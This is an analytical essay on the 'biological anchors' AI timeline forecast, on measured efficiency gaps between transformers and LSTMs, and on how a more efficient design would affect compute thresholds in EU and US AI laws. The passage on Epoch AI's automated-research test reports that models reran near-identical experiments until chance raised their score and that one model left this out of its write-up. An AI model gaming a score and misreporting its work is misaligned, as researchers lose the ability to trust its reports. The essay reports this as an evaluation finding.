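The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds (about 32 years). Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models learn from far more examples than people do and partly because babies are born with much already built in. She then gave less probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used or could easily have afforded, since nobody had built transformative AI with them. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

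Three more anchors start from the brain's running compute and work out the training from the way neural networks learn:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8

*F* is the compute needed to run the model for one "subjective second", the time it takes to handle as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10^16 FLOP, ten times the brain's. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which she put at about 3×10^14. *K* is a constant, about 1,700, and *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of pieces of experience the model has to learn from. *H* is the length of each piece, measured as the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a change made the model better or worse.

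Cotra was least sure about *H*. A model that answers customers' calls gets useful feedback within minutes. But transformative AI might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution could select for that ability only over whole generations. She therefore made short, medium and long versions of the estimate.

The genome anchor uses the same running compute as these three and a horizon of at least a year, but only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons.

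| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 3×10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
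| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not have been enough with 2020 methods. These figures come from the report itself, and some published summaries differ. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the short-horizon version 15% and the long-horizon version 20%, with medians of 10^32 and 10^37. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45 for evolution.

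### Worms, mice and bees

Nematodes, the small worms that include *C. elegans*, supply the evolution anchor with its number. The calculation has three steps:

1. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time. If each does 10,000 FLOP/s, they do 10^25 FLOP/s together.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^41 FLOP.

All living humans do nearly as much, about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, but there have been billions of us for only a tiny part of that history. Cotra took the nematode as the average ancestor and acknowledged that she had spent little time on this anchor. Her figure of 10,000 FLOP/s roughly matches the worm's 7,500 synapses and leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. With Carlsmith's highest allowance for that computation, the worm would need 3×10^8 FLOP/s and the anchor would rise to about 3×10^45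 FLOP, while a raven's efficiency would not affect it.

Mice and bees enter through an argument about learning. Cotra guessed that a model would need to be larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and an hour of play for each piece of experience:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

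That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which could explain why nobody had done it. If a model needed only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, the same training would have cost less than $3 million, and Cotra thought someone would probably have done it. She counted the fact that nobody had as evidence against the genome anchor. Her argument's estimate of the mouse brain's size rests on a doubtful total of a trillion synapses.

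Cotra also used bees as a check on running compute. Her framework implied that the AI models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw nothing obviously inconsistent with that. She reasoned that if her training estimates were ten orders of magnitude too low, those models should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly, and that if the estimates were ten orders too high, the models should already have matched primates or large birds.

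This check can detect enormous errors but not moderate ones. It also requires a single scale for ranking models against animals. Whether GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, was more capable than a mouse depends on the task. It could write passable English, which no mouse can do, but it could not find its way around a kitchen, which a mouse can.

### How far the methods of 2020 were behind the brain

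Even with a perfect estimate of the brain's computation, Cotra needed to know how much more or less an AI model would use for the same work. In one part of her report, she put 2020 methods at about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She drew on Paul Christiano's brief comparison of machines with living things that do the same job.

By Cotra's account, machines typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. A dialysis machine draws about 170 watts, averaged over the week, while a kidney probably uses about half a watt. The V100 chip does perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as much computation per watt as a brain. Solar panels turn slightly more of the light that reaches them into usable energy than leaves do, but they take about 4,000 days to produce as much energy as was used to make them,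 while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day.

David Schneider-Joseph objected to this in a 2026 comment, which Astral Codex Ten shared in *Open Thread 422*. He pointed out that most of these cases had little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have produced much the same figure 20 years earlier or later. Alexander, who writes the blog, wondered whether everyone had missed the problem.

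This is a good objection. Comparisons involving kidneys and leaves don't show whether a network needs more arithmetic than a brain to recognise a face. Only the chip comparison would have looked very different in 2000, when processors did roughly a thousandth as much per watt, but it measures hardware. A better chip uses less energy per operation but doesn't change the number of operations a task needs. The bee comparison has faults, but it is more relevant than the one with the dialysis machine because it tests actual algorithms on an actual task.

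The damage to the forecast is limited because Cotra did not apply the full 2.5 orders of magnitude. Her central estimate of the compute needed to run the AI is only one order of magnitude above the brain's. Using all 2.5 would have raised that estimate about 30-fold and her estimate of training compute about 500-fold.

### From a more efficient design to an earlier date

Training compute changes so much more than running compute because a smaller model uses less compute each time it runs and, in Cotra's formula, also needs less data. If the number of parameters falls in proportion to running compute, training compute varies as running compute to the power 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A design that needs a tenth of the running compute therefore needs 10^1.8, or about 63, times less training compute.

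The saving in years depends on how fast developers gain effective compute, which is the amount of computation they can afford multiplied by how much better their methods have become. If it grows *g*-fold a year, a saving of *S* in training compute brings the date forward by

years = log(*S*) ÷ log(*g*)

A 100-fold saving equals log(100) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 3.6 years of growth in effective compute if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 1.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the first rate is roughly what Cotra expected and the second is what Epoch AI measured. The table uses both rates to convert several savings in running compute into years, including the raven's apparent advantage over the chimpanzee, which is 6-fold per pallial neuron and 13-fold per neuron in the whole brain.

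| Running compute falls by a factor of | Training compute falls by a factor of | Years earlier at 3.6-fold growth | Years earlier at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 63 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 9.7 | 5.2 |

If an AI design exceeded the efficiency Cotra assumes by as much as a raven's efficiency seems to exceed a chimpanzee's, the forecast would move one to four years earlier. Even this estimate favors the raven, because it assumes that the two animals have equal general ability. A thousandfold advantage would move the forecast much more, but only comparisons as lopsided as bees against chimpanzees produce an advantage that large.

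The exponent of 1.8 also applies only to the three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight. The genome anchor has a fixed number of parameters, so its training compute falls no faster than running compute. The lifetime anchor would fall in proportion to running compute if it were based on a more efficient brain than ours.

The animal evidence gives some reason to doubt that the second saving exists. Pigeons need more practice than crows, so a smaller brain may go with a greater need for experience. Cotra's exponent describes how much data a network of a given size takes to train, not how much two different designs would need to reach the same ability. If a leaner design needed as much data, a 13-fold saving in running compute would cut training compute only 13-fold, worth about two years at the slower rate and one at the faster. If it needed more data, the saving in training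 compute could disappear.

### What the bee result did to the forecast

In the bee comparison, a vision model used a thousandth of a bee's computation. When Shor put this result into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2035.

A shift of 15 years is larger than any in the table, for two reasons. Cotra started from ten times the brain's running compute, so switching to a thousandth of the brain's lowers the starting point by four orders of magnitude. Her model also assumed slower growth after 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, methods would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years, which together make about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate the simple calculation gives 18 years, and the full model gives less because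 some anchors respond less strongly.

Shor advised moving the median only to about 2045, given how uncertain the result was. That caution was justified, because most of the move to 2035 came from one doubtful estimate of how much arithmetic a small network does. Counting the vision model's operations directly and applying Rohin Shah's discount puts transformative AI at two and a half times the brain's running compute. That is a quarter of what Cotra assumed, so it would still bring the date forward, but only by about three years at her rate of growth.

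### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that adjusting the inputs would not help, because he believed no fixed amount of hardware produces a given level of intelligence. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he also expected a paradigm shift that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and people could by 1920, but a trend line for the efficiency of earlier machines would not have shown when it would become possible.

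He can argue for earlier dates without knowing what the new paradigm is. Existing methods would either succeed soon or take until the 2050s, which would give researchers decades to find something better. Either way, the 2050s are too late for a central forecast.

Part of the objection is that averaging helps only when the guesses scatter around the truth. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If someone multiplies five quantities and each guess is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But if the number of FLOP performed by all the nematodes that ever lived has no bearing on how much compute an AI model needs, giving that number 10% of the weight only makes the estimate look as if it covers the possibilities.

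Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method. Holden Karnofsky agrees there with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but still finds the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which is a very wide range for an estimate. But effective compute that grows 3.6-fold a year crosses that range in 23 years, and at 10.7-fold growth it takes less than 13. So a forecaster who knows almost nothing about how much compute is required can still say something about which decade it will be reached in, as long as growth continues.

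Both limits are uncertain. The upper limit counts only nervous systems, but repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environments. Cotra expected environments to need much less compute than the models in them. She put the chance that evolution's compute would not be enough at 10% and said that 25% would be defensible. The lower limit may be too high because, as Yudkowsky argued, a sufficiently different algorithm could need less compute.

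The animal evidence supports Yudkowsky only modestly. In reasonably fair comparisons, species differ in efficiency by closer to a factor of ten than a factor of a million, though his claim is about designs that no animal has.

### What the forecast got wrong

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In 2026 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* tried to work out where her original forecast had failed, using data that wasn't available when she made it. It draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of a later model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson's model added AI's contribution to its own development and had a median of 2043.

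Cotra and Davidson predicted fairly accurately how much developers would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. They made a small error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a larger one by underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected it to make a given amount of compute about 1.3 times as useful each year, while Epoch AI's estimate was about 3 times. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, adjusted its rate downward, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

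In a simple extrapolation, correcting the growth rate of effective compute brings the forecast forward by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3×10^34, about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Effective compute reaches the anchor in about 2041 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grows 10.7-fold. (Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow.) When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030. At the old growth rate, a design a thousand times more efficient would have brought the date forward by only about five years.

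Alexander concludes that the framework was sound but one bad input made its forecast wrong. He adds that the odd anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and the anchor based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours or days, gives nearly the same answer by itself. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right about the dates but not, so far, about the reason, since existing methods succeeded before any new paradigm appeared.

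One reply is that critics had identified this weakness beforehand. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned algorithmic progress as an example, although his main target was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected and that her model was overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and allowing for a wide range of growth rates would have raised that figure.

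Whether a new paradigm has appeared is also debatable. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses more compute when the model runs instead of during training. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander grants that reasoning models put a kink in the trend for how long a task AI can complete, but he considers the kink too small to count as what Yudkowsky predicted. That seems fair, because reasoning models are still neural networks trained in broadly the same way. But a forecast that tracks only training compute will miss gains from compute used at run time, even if its estimate of the brain's computing power is accurate.

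The retrospective supports its claims about growth better than it supports the anchors themselves. Its corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but that agreement doesn't test the anchors. Even the arrival of transformative AI in 2030 would be only a weak test. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by about a year, so an anchor could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the forecast would miss by only about three years.

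## Measured differences in efficiency between AI architectures

AI researchers can measure differences in efficiency, which biologists have to infer from test scores. They can train two designs on the same text at a range of sizes and record how much computation each run took.

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times less training compute one design needs than another to perform equally well. If an old design takes 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one takes 10^19, the gain is 10. For language models, the score is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. No model can predict text perfectly, so researchers often estimate the lowest possible loss and subtract it.

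The best-studied comparison is between recurrent networks and transformers, two architectures (ways of arranging a network). A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Until 2017 the leading kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory) network. The transformer, which a Google team introduced that year, can look back at earlier words directly instead of relying on a summary. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers.

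### A 22,000-fold gain and where it came from

Much of the later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and year of publication. The year stands in for better methods, which get more out of each parameter and each word of data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.7 times a year, which others round to three.

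At a rate like this, efficiency would improve roughly 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014. Ho and colleagues call that extrapolation naive, since they did not see even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They estimate that the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 45.7.

Statistics on published models make it hard to separate the effects of size and method, because models got bigger as methods got better. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If the more skilled developers also used more compute, the true rate could be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

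In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the gain by swapping the components of a small modern transformer for older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from moving from the LSTM to the transformer, multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9 because the improvements overlap.

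They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. For the transformer, *A* is 86.2 and *α* is 0.093. For the LSTM, they are 39.7 and 0.067. To find the compute-equivalent gain, we choose a target for the left-hand side, such as 2.5, and solve for *C*:

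- transformer: (86.2 ÷ 2.5)^(1 ÷ 0.093) ≈ 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP
- LSTM: (39.7 ÷ 2.5)^(1 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP

The LSTM needs about 25 times as much. With an easier target of 3.4, the answers are 1.3 × 10^15 and 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP, and the ratio is only about 7. (Gundlach and colleagues report 29 and 7.9, a little more than these rounded figures give.)

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because the transformer's loss falls more steeply. On these curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer would be about 77 times as efficient. For 2023 models, which they assume use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early kind of transformer increased efficiency 352-fold.

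The estimated total efficiency gain for 2023 is 3,360-fold. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a correction in 2022, when researchers realised they had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Two changes therefore explain most of the gain, which had appeared to come from a steady series of inventions.

The total is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. If the difference between the two slopes is off by up to a quarter in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so the LSTM may be better than its curve suggests.

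This also makes any annual rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. If developers stopped inventing and just trained larger transformers every year, their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### Data, training recipes and time to think

Architecture is only one of the things that changed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated its effect from that of data by training models on many combinations of the two. They combined published recipes for building and training a model, one from each year between 2019 and 2025, with public text collections from the same years. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest came from much larger collections, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model most.

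At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes gave a gain of about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. This is less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the separate gains, so these gains overlap too.

Patel and Han do not conclude that work on architecture was unimportant. Many changes to the transformer keep the training of very large models from breaking down, and small runs would not show that benefit. Careful filtering of training data may also help a large model less, because it has room to learn from bad text as well as good. Their scores came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and harder coding tests might have favoured different data.

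In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, gives an example from outside the laboratory. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. A small modern model called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

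The split is a guess, and only the first factor is based on a measured trend. But data gets a larger share than the learning algorithm, which is consistent with the experiments.

Other methods save training compute by moving the computation somewhere else. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, much as a count of a young raven's practice doesn't include the evolution of its brain.

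Reasoning models use extra computation when they answer. Epoch AI estimates that this improved early reasoning models' performance on science and mathematics questions by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. The table compares these gains.

| Change | Saving in training compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 8 to 29 times | Experiments on small models |
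| LSTM to early transformer | About 350 times | Extrapolation to the compute of 2023 |
| Newer transformer recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 times | Experiments on small models |
| Newer training data, 2019 to 2025 | 12 times | Experiments on small models |
| Using only part of the network for each word | About 2 times | Estimates from earlier studies |
| Reasoning before answering | About 10 times | Test scores of released models |

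### Why the yearly estimates differ so much

*The Closing Window* (2026) quotes published estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Ho has raised his best guess to a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. His new estimate covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, which his 2024 estimate left out.

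If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are recognisably the same kind of network. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in architecture could explain such a gain, and credits better data and the transformer's advantage, which grows with scale. He also warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

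The high estimates and the small experiments therefore measure different things. The rate of 1.57 times a year measures progress from public recipes and data on cheap training runs. The rate of 10 times a year covers everything that lets a developer reach last year's score with less compute, including text written by stronger models. The higher rate is more useful for a forecast like Cotra's, which used too low a rate, but the lower one comes closer to measuring the effect of design.

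The compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability has also fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of the price of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the researchers found that the price for models with public weights fell about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks most of that fall comes from distillation, so it may be weak evidence about architecture.

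*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes the progress of frontier models mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. It finds that better techniques had their largest effects on models below the frontier.

### Whether designs differ by orders of magnitude

To reach the same performance, an LSTM needs about ten times as much training compute as a transformer in the range where researchers have trained both. At the sizes that matter commercially, it probably needs a hundred times as much or more, although nobody has trained an LSTM that large to check. This is good evidence that capability per unit of training compute can vary greatly between designs. It also shows that a design's advantage may be several times larger in a big model than in a small one.

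Efficiency gains from architecture changes since 2017 have been much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same scaling slope for a transformer with early components as for a modern one, so the advantage of the newer components should not grow much with scale. Splitting a transformer into "experts" and using only a few of them for each word probably improves efficiency by about a factor of two. Byrnes estimates that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the 2022 correction, together amount to less than a factor of ten.

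The transformer is harder to compare with its newer alternatives. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, not later versions such as xLSTM, so their result is not evidence that every recurrent network lags so far behind. The factor of 7.2 from Ho and colleagues compares transformers with a mixture of other designs, including some newer ones, but it is an average over published models rather than the result of a controlled test.

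A design that cut training compute a hundredfold would save a large developer a lot of money, so developers' continued use of transformers suggests that no known alternative does this at full scale. But developers could have overlooked such a design, because one that improves faster with scale can seem ordinary in a small trial. The transformer's own advantage was only about sevenfold in the smallest comparisons.

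### The case for a brain-like design

Byrnes expects a much larger jump in efficiency. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a learning algorithm like the brain's, and that it will reach human level after training on something like a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that the training will take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022.

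His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and most of what it can do comes from learning rather than from built-in knowledge.
2. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, so the algorithm must be fairly simple.
3. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.
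4. Language models cannot found and run a large company without human help, so they must lack that algorithm and make up for it with huge amounts of data and computing.
5. Different learning algorithms have different curves relating compute to performance, as the LSTM and the transformer do, so today's curves are no guide to the next design.

A thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4 is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Spread over the first 32 years of a human life, about a billion seconds, this comes to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the human brain and 50 times below his central figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound and argues for lowering Carlsmith's estimates somewhat. The claimed thousandfold reduction is therefore within the range of serious estimates, but only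 if the brain does unusually little computation and engineers can match its efficiency.

People's ability to learn from little experience makes the idea more appealing. Someone who takes in 20,000 words a day reaches about 150 million by the age of 20. Patel and Han describe the largest models as training on hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), around a million times as much. In an earlier essay, *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that AI has become much better at learning from few examples and thinks developers have mostly given it more and better data.

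But a design that needs little data may still need a lot of compute. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, so GPT-4's training took only 20 times as much. Across his full range of estimates, the training took between a fifth as much computation as the brain and 2,000 times as much. A person learns from far fewer words than a language model but may do far more computation per word, and much of that computation goes to seeing, moving and other bodily functions.

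Learning from few examples would matter even if it saved no compute. Epoch AI tests whether AI systems get better with repeated play of the little-known game Earthborne Rangers, because a model that can learn on the job could pick up dangerous capabilities after its developer has finished testing and released it.

### The case against it

The simplest objection is that no such design exists. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced the algorithm. Byrnes replies that useful ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. That is a fair reply to anyone who says a breakthrough is impossible, but it doesn't support any particular number.

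Evolution was also constrained by the food a brain consumes and the weight it adds, while AI developers are constrained by chips, electricity and memory. A synapse stores a value and uses it in the same place, but a chip has to fetch the value from memory. An algorithm that is efficient in living tissue could therefore be inefficient on a graphics card. Other algorithms may run better on chips, because learned values can be copied exactly between them and they send signals much faster than neurons do.

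In the online debate around *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one participant argued that biology is not very efficient, because the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum. Like the comparison of a kidney with a dialysis machine, this argument concerns energy, not the number of operations a task needs.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepts that a new paradigm is possible but doubts that its first version would be the most efficient. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that he expects developers to first build a worse version, combine it with language models and run it on their largest computers. He thinks that by the time anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would have spent over a year using a related but less efficient system to automate much of AI research.

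Greenblatt points to Go, where a program learning from its own games needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. A simple idea can also take years to make practical. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing such models took many years of research.

Byrnes reads the record since 2018 as a sign that researchers soon exhaust what a given approach can offer, so a very large gain has to come from a different one. He calls this weak evidence, and the record would look the same if no better approach existed. A thousandfold saving is still conceivable, since the transformer may already have a 350-fold advantage over the LSTM at scale. But that advantage grew with the size of the model, whereas Byrnes's argument depends on a design that is already enormously better at a small size.

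### Asking AI to find a better method

A more efficient design might appear sooner if AI systems could do this research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test run by Epoch AI. The researchers picked a recent paper by human authors that describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper. The researchers gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked it to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

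Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol left this out of its write-up. Fable 5's method did not help. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Sol's method also slowed training, and the researchers cut the figure to 15% after accounting for this and excluding gains from repeated runs.

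The models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the paper and rebuilt part of the method, which gave it the highest score of any model, but it still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and stopped after several bad results.

Epoch AI's test covered one task based on one paper, and the models are improving quickly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate evaluation and attributes the failure to a lack of creativity and judgement. The target in Epoch AI's test was also modest, a better way to carry out one stage of training. A new architecture with a thousandfold advantage would presumably be much harder to find, unless it is as simple as Byrnes believes.

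### How these gaps compare with the animal ones

The measured efficiency gaps between AI architectures are about as large as the apparent gap between ravens and chimpanzees. Under Cotra's formula, the raven's apparent advantage per neuron would reduce training compute by a factor of 25 or 100. The transformer reduces it relative to the LSTM by a factor of 8 to 29 in small models and about 77 at the scale of 2017.

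The AI figures are much better evidence. Both networks trained on the same text, and the loss has no ceiling like the perfect score on the tube task. The loss also covers every kind of writing in the sample, so a network cannot do well by learning one trick. But it is a poor guide to any particular dangerous capability, such as hacking, because it is an average over all the text.

Researchers in these experiments find the least compute that each architecture needs to reach the same loss, so they don't get ratios as large as the largest among animals. If they instead gave a tiny network and a huge one a question that both can answer, they could produce a figure as absurd as the 28,000-fold one for bees and chimpanzees.

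Varying a model's size also shows how an architecture's advantage changes with scale, which animal studies cannot show. If the two curves are extrapolated downward, they meet at around 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM is more efficient than the transformer. A researcher who could test them only at that scale would conclude that the choice of architecture hardly matters. Comparisons with birds may have the same problem, because no bird in them has nearly as many neurons in its pallium as a human. Even if the bird layout is more efficient in a small brain, it might lose that advantage in a large one.

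## What this means for laws that use compute thresholds

Lawmakers have to set a compute threshold before they know which designs developers will use. A more efficient design would weaken the law less if officials could lower the threshold quickly or had another way to regulate dangerous models that fall below it.

### The four laws

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that use compute thresholds. The EU's and California's already apply, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from that date.

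The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). The Commission can also designate a model that used less. Providers have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once they meet the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and may argue that their model is an exception. Otherwise they must deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

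The three American laws define a "frontier model" in almost the same words, as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The definition appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The model's developer must publish a short report on release and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

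Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they test for and limit catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Illinois also requires them to have a yearly independent audit, which no other state does, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

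| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Start | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The Commission adopts a delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million, for the further duties | January 2026 | The Legislature amends the law; officials make yearly recommendations from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same | January 2027 | The legislature amends the law; yearly recommendations from January 2028 |
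| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The legislature amends the law; yearly recommendations from January 2029 |

A delegated act lets the Commission change details of an existing law without passing a new one. The European Parliament and national governments have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

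Earlier drafts of California's bill also included a fast procedure. They would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It could use that power to ask for more reporting, but the 10^26 figure is part of the statute.

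### A design that needs a tenth or a hundredth of the compute

Suppose a law's threshold is 10^26 FLOP and someone finds a design that reaches any given level of ability with a tenth, or a hundredth, of the training compute. Each row of this table represents one level of ability.

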